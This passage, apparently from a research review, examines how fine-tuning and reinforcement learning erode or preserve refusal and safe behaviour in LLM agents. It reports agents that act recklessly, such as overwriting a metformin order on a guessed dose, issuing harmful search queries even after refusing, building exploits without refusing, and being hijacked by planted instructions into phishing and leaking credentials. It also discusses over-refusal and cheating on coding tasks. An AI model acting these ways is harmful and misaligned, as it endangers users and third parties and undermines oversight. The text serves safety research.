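Some of the evidence for this account comes from Llama. Before training, all of its refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on RedCode-Exec began with "I can't". The WebDojo figure is partly a result of the scoring, because WebDojo's script detects refusals by such phrases. After training on web demonstrations, Llama assigned high probability to opening tokens associated with carrying out the task.

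Hahm and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, then applied them to the trained agents. The probe scores were positive in all three agents when averaged over the whole text of a harmful web task, which means information about harm was still present, but they were negative at the final token before the response. In Llama, for example, the average was 6.1 and the final score was −4.9. The positive averages agree with the finding in *DataShield* that harmless training leaves the perception of harm in place. But the researchers trained the probes on chat instructions, not web tasks, and the averages cover only the trained agents, so they can't be used to measure how far training lowered the final score.

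### Adding a prefix to the response

If the opening words matter so much, an operator may be able to restore refusals by supplying those words. Hahm and colleagues tested this by making every response from the trained Llama agents begin with "I can't". The table gives the results as percentages.

| Outcome | No prefix | "I can't" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2 | 0.0 |
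| Harmful code tasks refused | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Harmful code tasks completed | 63.4 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| Household chores completed | 84.3 | 46.8 |

The perfect refusal rate in the web domain is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers inserted the words that their script counts as a refusal. The drop in completed harmful tasks to zero is better evidence that the prefix worked. However, the prefix also caused a lot of over-refusal, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about half in both domains.

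The prefix was much less effective on harmful code tasks. The agent still completed 48.1% of them with "I can't" at the start of every response, so the first-token account can't fully explain the loss of refusal in code agents.

Hahm and colleagues developed Prefix Injection Guard (PING) to reduce over-refusal by searching for a better opening prefix. GPT-4o proposes several prefixes, and the researchers test each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. They give the highest-scoring prefixes back to GPT-4o as examples and repeat the process. The selected prefixes were usually general statements of intent. The one for Gemini's code agent was "As a prudent and ethical assistant, I will avoid the potential risk."

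With its best prefix, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. Refusal rates rose by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web across the three open-weight models, and by 44.6 points in code across five models, including the two closed ones. Success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points in each domain. The gains in code varied greatly, and the open-weight agents still refused only 30 to 64% of the harmful coding tasks.

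The small drop in success on ordinary tasks probably understates the over-refusal. Household chores and route planning look nothing like the harmful tasks, so an agent that refused every request containing an alarming word could still do well on them. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, would be a harder test. WebDojo's harmless tasks come closer to this, but the researchers used only seven of them to choose the web prefixes and don't report PING's results on the rest.

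Where the text goes also seems to matter, though it can work in places other than the start of the response. When the researchers searched for a sentence to add to the end of the user's request instead, the Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of the harmful tasks. They had to use that position for the closed models, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini refused 73.0% and 69.5% of the harmful code tasks.

PING adds a prefix and leaves the agent's parameters unchanged, so it protects someone who downloads the open-weight model only if they add the prefix too. Including refusals in the demonstrations would build the protection into the model, but Hahm and colleagues did not test that. In Qi and colleagues' chat experiment, mixing in refusals prevented less than half of the increase in harmful answers.

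### Agents that act before they have the facts

On ToolEmu, all 19 released open-weight models that Plaut examined typically acted at the first opportunity instead of first gathering the information they needed. He had expected the released models to handle ToolEmu's mostly legitimate but risky requests safely, and training for helpfulness to then cause a similar loss of safety.

In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but didn't say how much larger. Qwen2.5 7B found the patient's latest order, guessed a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote the order. The evaluator gave it 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After Plaut trained the model for safety, it asked the user to confirm the new dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

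Only 13 of the 19 models are distinct, because Plaut counted some Qwen3 models several times, with written reasoning on or off and at different levels of numerical precision. Their average safety scores ranged from 1.23 to 1.80 with Qwen3 32B as the evaluator and from 0.90 to 1.42 with GPT-5 mini. The closed model GPT-5 scored 2.62 and 2.28, respectively. The newest open-weight models in the group date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently. Still, the low scores suggest that developers' safety training, whatever its effect on refusal, had not taught these models to check before acting.

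### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Because the released models had little safety to lose, Plaut first trained four of them to be safer and then trained them for helpfulness. The four were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Phi 4 (14B).

Plaut built the training data by running 27 language models on all 144 ToolEmu tasks, which gave 3,888 records. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini each scored every record for safety and helpfulness. Plaut then formed preference pairs from records of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. The preferred record was the safer one in one set of pairs, the more helpful one in another, and the one with the higher average of both scores in a third.

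He ran DPO with LoRA on half of the tasks and tested the models on the other half, using three seeds that each split the tasks differently. Each judge evaluated the models trained on the other judge's scores. This guarded against models that had only learned to satisfy a particular judge, though both judges used the same definitions of safety and helpfulness.

To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

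$$
\text{Persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}
$$

Each $S$ is the average safety score after the training named in its subscript. Suppose a model scores 1.2 after helpfulness training only, 2.6 after safety training only, and 2.25 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is $(2.25 - 1.2)/(2.6 - 1.2) = 0.75$. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the safety gain, and a value of 1 means that the full gain remained.

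In the experiment, average persistence was 0.84, meaning 84% of the safety gain remained. This average was the same for both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tried, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. A LoRA with more added parameters gave averages of 0.80 and 0.92. The table shows the scores behind the main result for $\beta = 0.05$, averaged over the four models and both judges.

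| Training | Safety, 0–3 | Helpfulness, 0–3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the developer's | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

These scores suggest that safety may have persisted because the helpfulness training had little effect. It did not raise the released models' average helpfulness, and after safety training it recovered only about a fifth of the helpfulness that the models had lost. Training that barely affects its own target is a weak test of whether safety can survive. Plaut acknowledges this possibility and doubts it, but he has not ruled it out.

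Part of what persisted may also have been inaction. An agent that refuses a task outright usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while one that gathers the facts before acting can score 3 on both. Safety training lowered average helpfulness by about 0.7 points, so the models were not mainly learning to complete the same tasks more carefully.

Across all versions, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.77$). This trade-off is not inherent to the tasks, since the training records showed almost no such relationship ($R^2 = 0.01$) and some closed models, including GPT-5.1, scored well on both measures.

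Training for safety and helpfulness together did not avoid the trade-off between them, but it used less data. Requiring a gap of 2 points in the average score left 2,093 pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other, compared with more than 10,000 in each of the other sets. Plaut compensated by going through the smaller sets three times, but this added no new examples. He leaves open whether the cause is a lack of data, a limitation of DPO or how safety and helpfulness interact in training.

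### Why the two agent experiments differ

Hahm and colleagues found that ordinary training made agents more dangerous, while Plaut found that most of the safety gain remained. The experiments differed in at least four ways, so these results don't contradict each other.

| | Hahm and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Released chat model | Model already trained for safety on ToolEmu |
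| Added data | Demonstrations of ordinary tasks | Pairs in which the more helpful record is preferred |
| Training method | SFT | DPO |
| What counts as safe | Refusing, or at least not completing, harmful tasks | Avoiding risky tool calls, mostly on legitimate tasks |

Hahm and colleagues and Plaut may reach different conclusions mainly because they define safety differently. An agent could stop refusing requests to buy cocaine but still ask for the missing dose when a nurse requests more metformin. Hahm and colleagues would report that this agent had lost safety, while Plaut would report that its safety had persisted.

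The starting models also differed in their safety training. Hahm and colleagues relied on the developers' original safety training, which may have included few examples of web browsing or running code. Plaut's models had just learned safe behaviour on ToolEmu, and he tested them on other tasks from the same benchmark, so their safety training closely matched the test.

The added data also differed. A demonstration shows the agent carrying out the task, and SFT makes that behaviour more likely whether or not a careful agent would have stopped to ask. In Plaut's helpfulness pairs, the preferred record was about as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the training did not consistently favour recklessness. DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, which here was the safety-trained version. Plaut argues that this constraint can't explain the persistence, because the earlier safety training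 had the same constraint and changed the models far more.

A direct comparison of SFT and DPO would start from a model that had learned both to refuse harmful tasks and to check before acting on legitimate ones. Researchers would train one copy with SFT on ordinary demonstrations and another with DPO, using the same demonstrations as the preferred records and less successful attempts at the same tasks as the rejected ones. Both copies would need to reach the same success rate on new harmless tasks, to rule out ineffective training as the cause of either result.

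The researchers would then test both copies and the starting model on harmful requests, matched harmless requests and ToolEmu's legitimate but risky requests, with several seeds for each. If only the SFT copy became less safe, the training method would be the likely cause. If both copies stopped refusing harmful requests but still checked before acting on legitimate ones, the studies' results would differ mainly because they defined safety differently. The researchers would also train a third copy on the same demonstrations with some refusals added, to test whether developers could prevent the loss of safety through the training data.

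## Experiments with reinforcement learning

In RL, a model learns from its own scored attempts instead of from demonstrations. When the tasks are harmless and the reward is verifiable, meaning an automatic check computes it, neither the tasks nor the reward refers to safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that verifiable rewards capture a narrow kind of quality and do not directly encode safety, tone or style. Training with such a reward can still change how a model responds to harmful requests, most clearly when the model has a search tool.

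### How rewarding correct answers shapes search queries

Most of the experiments use one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both give each token of an attempt an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected. They then maximise the average of this quantity over the tokens:

$$
\min\big(u_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}
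$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 0.75, the quantity grows until the token is 1.2 times as probable as before and then stays at 0.9, so raising the probability further in a single update has no benefit. The search experiments leave out the tokens in search results because the model did not write them.

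PPO and GRPO calculate the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial attempt, so the advantage can vary from token to token. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task, as in the earlier Olmo 3 example, and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

Suppose a model attempts the question "In what year did the Skerry Point lighthouse open?" eight times. In four attempts, it searches for the question almost word for word and gets the right answer three times. In the other four, it searches for "history of lighthouses" and gets the right answer once. The mean reward is 0.5. Attempts with the copied query average 0.75, so their average advantage is 0.25, while the others average 0.25, so theirs is −0.25. Training therefore makes the model more likely to copy the question into its search.

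Copying the user's question into the search query works well for questions like this one. But if a user asks how to read a partner's messages without being noticed, copying the question produces a harmful query, which a looser search about privacy law would avoid. A model that has learned to copy questions may search for the harmful query even though no harmful question appeared in its training.

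### Search queries on harmful requests

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether this happens. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B. They trained each model with PPO and with GRPO on two sets of factual questions, using either Google or a copy of Wikipedia for searches. There were 16 runs, each with one seed.

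The reward encouraged the model to search as well as to answer correctly. A correct answer earned 1.0 if the model had reasoned and searched in the required order, and 0.8 if it had not. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, and 0.2 otherwise.

The researchers collected 1,170 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used 871 of them for the main tests. An LLM judge scored how firmly each response refused, how safe its text was and how safe each search query was. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. On a sample of 100 requests, the judge's scores correlated well with those of two human raters (0.82 to 0.88), who were slightly stricter.

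In ordinary use, written refusal changed little. With Wikipedia search, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal score rose from 91.8 before RL to 92.5 after, and Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1. With web search, the scores fell by 4.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. The models often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime.

With web search, the RL-trained Llama sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues don't give this figure for the starting model, but they mention that it usually refused outright and rarely searched, so RL probably caused much of the harmful searching. Larger models did not reliably send safer queries. After GRPO, queries had an average safety score of 22.8 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 51.0 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

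The researchers then made the models search before they could refuse. They report that query safety fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama relative to the starting models. However, these percentages match the published scores only when each RL-trained model is compared with itself. Forcing a search lowered the RL-trained Qwen's score from 72.3 to 22.7 and the RL-trained Llama's from 37.5 to 11.4. The starting models also scored low when forced to search, so RL itself lowered query safety by much less than 69%.

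The table shows this for web search and PPO. The forced scores after RL are averages over four ways of forcing the search.

| Model | Condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before RL, ordinary | 95.8 | 95.0 | not given |
| | After RL, ordinary | 91.1 | 91.0 | 64.7 |
| | Before RL, forced | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| | After RL, forced | 76.1 | 73.2 | 29.4 |
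| Llama 3.2 3B | Before RL, ordinary | 98.8 | 97.2 | not given |
| | After RL, ordinary | 97.2 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| | Before RL, forced | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| | After RL, forced | 82.1 | 79.9 | 18.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that all three scores fall further in RL-trained models than in the starting models. In these figures, only query safety is clearly lower after RL, by about 8 points in Qwen and 4 in Llama. These gaps are approximate because the forced scores before RL come from a separate experiment, which may have forced the search differently.

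The RL-trained models also kept searching for longer. Asked about money laundering, the starting Qwen model ran one safe search and stopped, while the RL-trained version ran three harmful ones, each about a different stage of the crime. Harmful queries could follow a refusal. When a response opened with a refusal inserted by the researchers, followed by a search, Llama's queries averaged a safety score of only 12.8 when it searched Wikipedia. Mistral Nemo similarly made tool calls alongside written refusals.

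GRPO lowered query safety more than PPO did. The researchers suggest this is because GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt equal credit, including the copied query. Another possible explanation is that the GRPO runs allowed up to four rounds of searching in training, while the PPO runs allowed only two.

### An internal direction and a reward penalty

To look for the cause, Yang and colleagues compared the starting models' activations at the marker that opens a search query. In Qwen, they took the average difference between harmful requests with and without a forced search. In Llama, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, forcing the search in both. Adding the resulting direction to each model's activations raised the number of safe queries from 78 to 158 out of 267 in Qwen and from 57 to 132 in Llama. The altered queries often included phrases such as "legal consequences".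 Qwen's direction was nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction, so the model seems to represent what to search for separately from whether to refuse.

Over 200 steps of GRPO, answers to ordinary questions became more accurate and forced queries became less safe. The activations also moved along the same directions, reaching about 2.5 times the starting models' value. The researchers attribute the harmful queries to this shift towards the harmful end.

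The direction of the effect does not fit this account. The paper defines each direction as pointing from harmless queries towards harmful ones, yet adding it made the queries safer and subtracting it made them less safe. The directions may track how harmful a request seems to the model, in which case adding them would make it more cautious, or one of the experiments may have the sign reversed. Until someone settles this, the shift has been shown to correlate with harmful searching but not to cause it.

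The researchers also used these directions to change the reward:

$$
r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\; h\cdot d)
$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the original reward, $d$ is the direction, and $h$ is the activation at the start of the query in a frozen copy of the starting model. Both $d$ and $h$ are scaled to length 1. The weight $\lambda$ was 16, so a correct answer with $h\cdot d = 0.04$ would receive a reward of $1 - 16 \times 0.04 = 0.36$ instead of 1. The penalty applied to about 10% of Qwen's queries on harmless questions and 14% of Llama's, which was enough to affect training without any harmful examples.

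With the penalty, forced queries scored 39.7 in Qwen and 24.8 in Llama, slightly above the starting models' 37.0 and 22.5, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The penalty thus removed the damage from RL, but the models still searched unsafely when forced, as they had before RL. A control run with a random direction recovered no safety, but none of its 30,016 training queries fell on the penalised side, so it amounted to training with no penalty. It therefore does not show that an equally strong penalty along another direction would fail.

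### Rewards for safe searching

A second set of experiments measured harmful answers as well as harmful queries, and did not force the models to search. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to answer factual questions using a copy of Wikipedia. They then tested the models on 919 harmful prompts from the RRB collection, 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 disguised prompts from the team that built WildJailbreak.

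The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model and the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Training and tools | RRB | StrongREJECT | Disguised prompts | TriviaQA correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, no search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 |
| Original model with search | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 |
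| PPO, correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 | 54.7 |
| PPO with safety rewards | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 54.9 |
| GRPO with safety rewards | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 53.7 |

Before any RL, giving the original model a search tool nearly doubled its rate of harmful answers on the first two sets. PPO then raised the rate further, by 9 percentage points on StrongREJECT. The 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar rise, from 52.7% to 63.5%.

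GRPO had the opposite effect on harm, although it improved TriviaQA scores by the same amount. A reward for correct answers therefore does not by itself determine whether a search agent becomes less safe. GRPO is also not consistently worse than PPO, although it seemed to be in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Because training was unstable, Zhan and colleagues used a KL penalty five times as strong as PPO's for their GRPO runs with safety rewards. If they also used it for the GRPO run that rewarded only correct answers, it may account for some of the difference between GRPO and PPO.

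For the safety rewards, the researchers mixed 12,204 harmful requests into the training questions. An LLM judge scored unsafe answers −1.5 and safe ones between 1 and 4, depending on how helpful they were. Each search query also earned a small reward if safe and a larger penalty if unsafe. These changes cut the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful answers by over 90%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised prompts.

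The 7-billion-parameter model also learned to search less. After PPO with safety rewards, it searched on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after PPO with the original reward. When it was trained without the reward for individual queries, it searched on 27.9% of the requests, and 5.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0.2% when that reward was included. Searching less can explain only part of the improvement, because even without a search tool the original model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of these requests and 81.7% of the disguised prompts.

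Blocking harmful queries did not prevent most harmful answers, although the two often occurred together. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe searches by the PPO agent trained without safety rewards, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents from the search results instead lowered the rate only to 35.2%. As with Mistral 7B in the ADMIT tests, much of the harmful content probably came from knowledge already in the model.

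The reduction of over 90% may be optimistic because the researchers describe using the same LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, for the training reward and the final scores. The training requests also came from the same source as the disguised test prompts. TriviaQA would not reveal over-refusal because its questions do not resemble harmful requests. Outside search, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* found that without explicit safety reasoning during training, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on harmful AgentHarm tasks fell from 87% to 59%, even though the model still had a tool for refusing.

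### Mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a more favourable conclusion about RL with verifiable rewards. They compared six RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with their starting models. They had trained three of the six themselves, and other groups had trained the rest. Five runs used mathematics problems and one used programming. Five used GRPO and one used REINFORCE++, another RL algorithm. They also included two models that other groups had trained with SFT on worked solutions to reasoning problems.

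The tests contained 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harms. None involved tools. HarmBench's classifier marked each response as harmful or not, and a second model scored how harmful it was. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points across the six RL runs and rose by 24.8 points across the two SFT models.

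The results differ between starting models, which the average does not show. The table combines the published rates from the five sets, weighted by size, and also lists scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | RL, mathematics | 26.0 → 28.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
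| Qwen2.5 Math 7B base | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 → 51.0 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B base | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 → 39.4 | 63.6 → 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5 → 16.9 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL, code | 14.5 → 15.2 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8 → 13.8 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8 → 25.0 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
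| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8 → 44.1 | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5 Math 7B, which had no instruction tuning and gave harmful responses to most of the prompts. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful responses rose slightly. The three instruction-tuned models are the most relevant to the loss of refusal, and their rates rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. On the largest prompt set, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That change is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but a different training seed might have given another result.

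These rises are far smaller than those after SFT, but the SFT models also gained 10 to 12 points on MATH500, while RL on mathematics barely changed the scores of the instruction-tuned models. Like Plaut's experiments with helpfulness training, these RL runs are therefore a weak test of whether safety survives training. The run on the base Qwen2.5 7B model is more informative. The model gained 13.6 points in mathematics while harmful responses rose by only 2.6, although it started with weaker safeguards than an instruction-tuned model.

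### The theoretical bound

Cho and colleagues also derived a limit on how much safety can change. They treat a response as following one of several paths. For a given prompt, path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the change in average safety is:

$$
S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}
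$$

The covariance and the average both use the starting model's probabilities for the paths. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The paper presents the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound, but the proof shows that the two sides are equal.

The invented model from earlier refuses a borderline prompt 80% of the time. In this example, the scorer gives 1 to any answer and 0 to any refusal, while refusals count as safe and answers as unsafe. With $\beta = 0.5$, $w$ is 1 for a refusal and $e^2$, or 7.39, for an answer. The average of $w$ is 2.28 and the covariance is −1.02. Dividing the covariance by the average gives −0.45, so safety falls from 80% to 35%. If the scorer gave both responses the same reward, $w$ would be constant, the covariance would be zero and safety would not change.

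Safety is therefore unchanged whenever success and safety are statistically independent. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed verifiable rewards come close to this, since solving an equation has little to do with whether a response is harmful. For other cases, they give a worst-case limit:

$$
|S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}
$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence also measures how far the optimal model $\pi^\star$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the invented example, the limit is 1.12, or 112 percentage points, which rules out nothing. A weaker KL penalty usually makes the limit even less informative. The researchers' runs used a $\beta$ of 0.001 or less, so at the optimum nearly all the probability would go to the most successful paths. If those paths had a total probability of $p$ in the starting model, the limit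 would be about $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, which is below 1 only when $p$ is over one half.

The result also depends on conditions that real training may not meet. Each path's success and safety must stay fixed while training changes only how often the model takes each path. Training must reach the optimum, but the team stopped its runs early. The KL penalty must be present, but Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) also describes RL runs without it.

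A more basic gap is that the calculation treats each prompt separately. It can show that rewarding correct mathematics does not favor a different response to a harmful request, but the model can still carry habits learned on mathematics over to requests where the reward never applied. The small rises in harmful responses after RL may be an example.

### How far the results conflict

Yang and colleagues' results for written responses in ordinary use are close to Cho and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues found that refusal scores changed by less than 5 points, and Cho and colleagues found that harmful responses rose by at most 4 points in instruction-tuned models. The clearest damage in Yang and colleagues' study was in search queries, which Cho and colleagues could not measure because their models had no tools.

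Search might differ from mathematics because the bound's independence condition can fail. A query that copies the question tends to be more successful than a loose one. If the question is harmful, the copied query is also less safe, so success and safety are not independent. The KL penalty that Yang and colleagues used did not prevent the queries from becoming less safe.

Forcing models to search makes the conflict look larger than it is, because it also lowered the starting models' scores. It exposes a weakness that refusals normally hide but does not show how often an agent would make harmful searches in ordinary use.

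Tool use does not fully explain the results, because Zhan and colleagues' two algorithms had opposite effects on search agents with similar accuracy. All three teams trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but with different data, settings and scorers. Researchers could run a fairer test by training one copy of that model on mathematics and another on search, with the same algorithm and comparable gains. They would then need to give both copies a search tool and score their answers and queries in ordinary use.

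### Alignment documents before RL

RL can also change the effects of earlier training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on documents about well-behaved AI made a model choose fewer misaligned actions, and the effect survived SFT and DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents in a closed model similar in size to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

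On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. On more varied chat tests, the models trained on aligned or misaligned documents scored at least as high as the model trained on neither, and the two sets of documents had similar effects on most tests. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned ones. On agent tests, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

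On topics the documents did not cover, further RL mattered more than which documents the model had read. Scores improved during RL on every chat test except one about blackmail, although the rewards did not concern safety. This is evidence against the idea that RL on reasoning tasks always makes models less aligned. But the tests measured deception, sabotage and similar behaviour more than refusal, and outsiders cannot repeat them on a closed model. OpenAI also describes the results as preliminary.

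### Computer use and large-scale coding

An agent that operates a computer can delete files or reveal passwords, whereas search tools only retrieve text. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B. The SFT data contained 2,199 records of ordinary tasks, 460 records in which the agent avoided a hazard such as a fake website and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. They then trained the agent with GRPO on 961 harmless tasks, rewarding it only for completing them.

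OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives the agent harmless-sounding instructions in situations where carrying them out causes harm, and the table shows how often the agent avoided that harm.

| Training | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the developer's | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT on ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
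| SFT on ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| SFT on all three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| SFT on all three, then RL | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Hahm and colleagues had not tested whether mixing refusals into demonstrations would protect an agent. In this study, 81 refusals, about 3% of the records, accounted for most of the gain in avoiding harm. RL then improved ordinary performance by 4.5 points and reduced harm avoidance by only 2 points. The published training objective has no KL penalty, so something else apparently preserved the safe behaviour.

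OS-BLIND counts refusals, safe workarounds and failed attempts the same way, so the agent may have avoided slightly less harm after RL only because it failed less often. Kang and colleagues also did not apply RL to an agent trained without refusals, or test agents on openly harmful requests before and after RL.

Their 961 tasks are also a small sample of the tasks current open-weight agents train on in large-scale RL for coding and computer use. Cho and colleagues' comparison includes a coding run, but they tested it only on written responses without tools. None of these experiments shows whether long training to pass software tests would make an agent more likely to run a damaging command. To find out, researchers would need to test checkpoints from immediately before and after such training on both harmful tasks and harmless ones that require the same commands.

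## Outside evaluations of released models

The training experiments mostly used small models and short runs. Government institutes, nonprofits and companies also test the much larger open-weight models that people download and deploy. These evaluations show what a finished model refuses, but they rarely show why, because the testers can't vary the model's training data.

### GLM-5.2 in chat and as an agent

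The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it through Z.ai's own interface on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the tests.

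The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported more mixed results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In chat, it gave the model 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways to get around safeguards.

CAISI then ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on 10 tasks from ExploitBench. Each task gives the agent a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that contains a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can from that flaw. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before a refusal or a block ended the tool calls, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

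This looks like the gap between chat and tool use described earlier, but the two tests also differ in wording, since only the chat requests state a malicious purpose. CAISI concludes that the safeguards fail when a request lacks overtly malicious framing. Giving the agent the same 10 tasks with a stated criminal purpose would help separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. The sample is also small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of 10 about 6% of the time.

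SaferAI and CAISI also seem to disagree about biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, while CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than US ones. The two evaluations used different tasks and accessed the model in different ways. CAISI downloaded the parameters and ran the model on its own servers, and it warns that results might differ through Z.ai's interface.

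In its comparison with US models, CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, including any separate classifiers that the developer runs to block dangerous requests. It added no such filters to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, since someone who downloads those models gets none. This is a fair test of what a user could obtain from each model. But some of the US models' refusals may come from the filters rather than from post-training, so the comparison among the three Chinese models is better evidence about the models themselves.

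### Instructions planted in an agent's data

An agent that reads email or web pages may find instructions there that its user never gave. CAISI calls it agent hijacking when an attacker plants such instructions to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending out the user's private data.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with US ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions, since the rates could be, for example, 12% for R1-0528 and 1% for the US models, or 60% and 5%.

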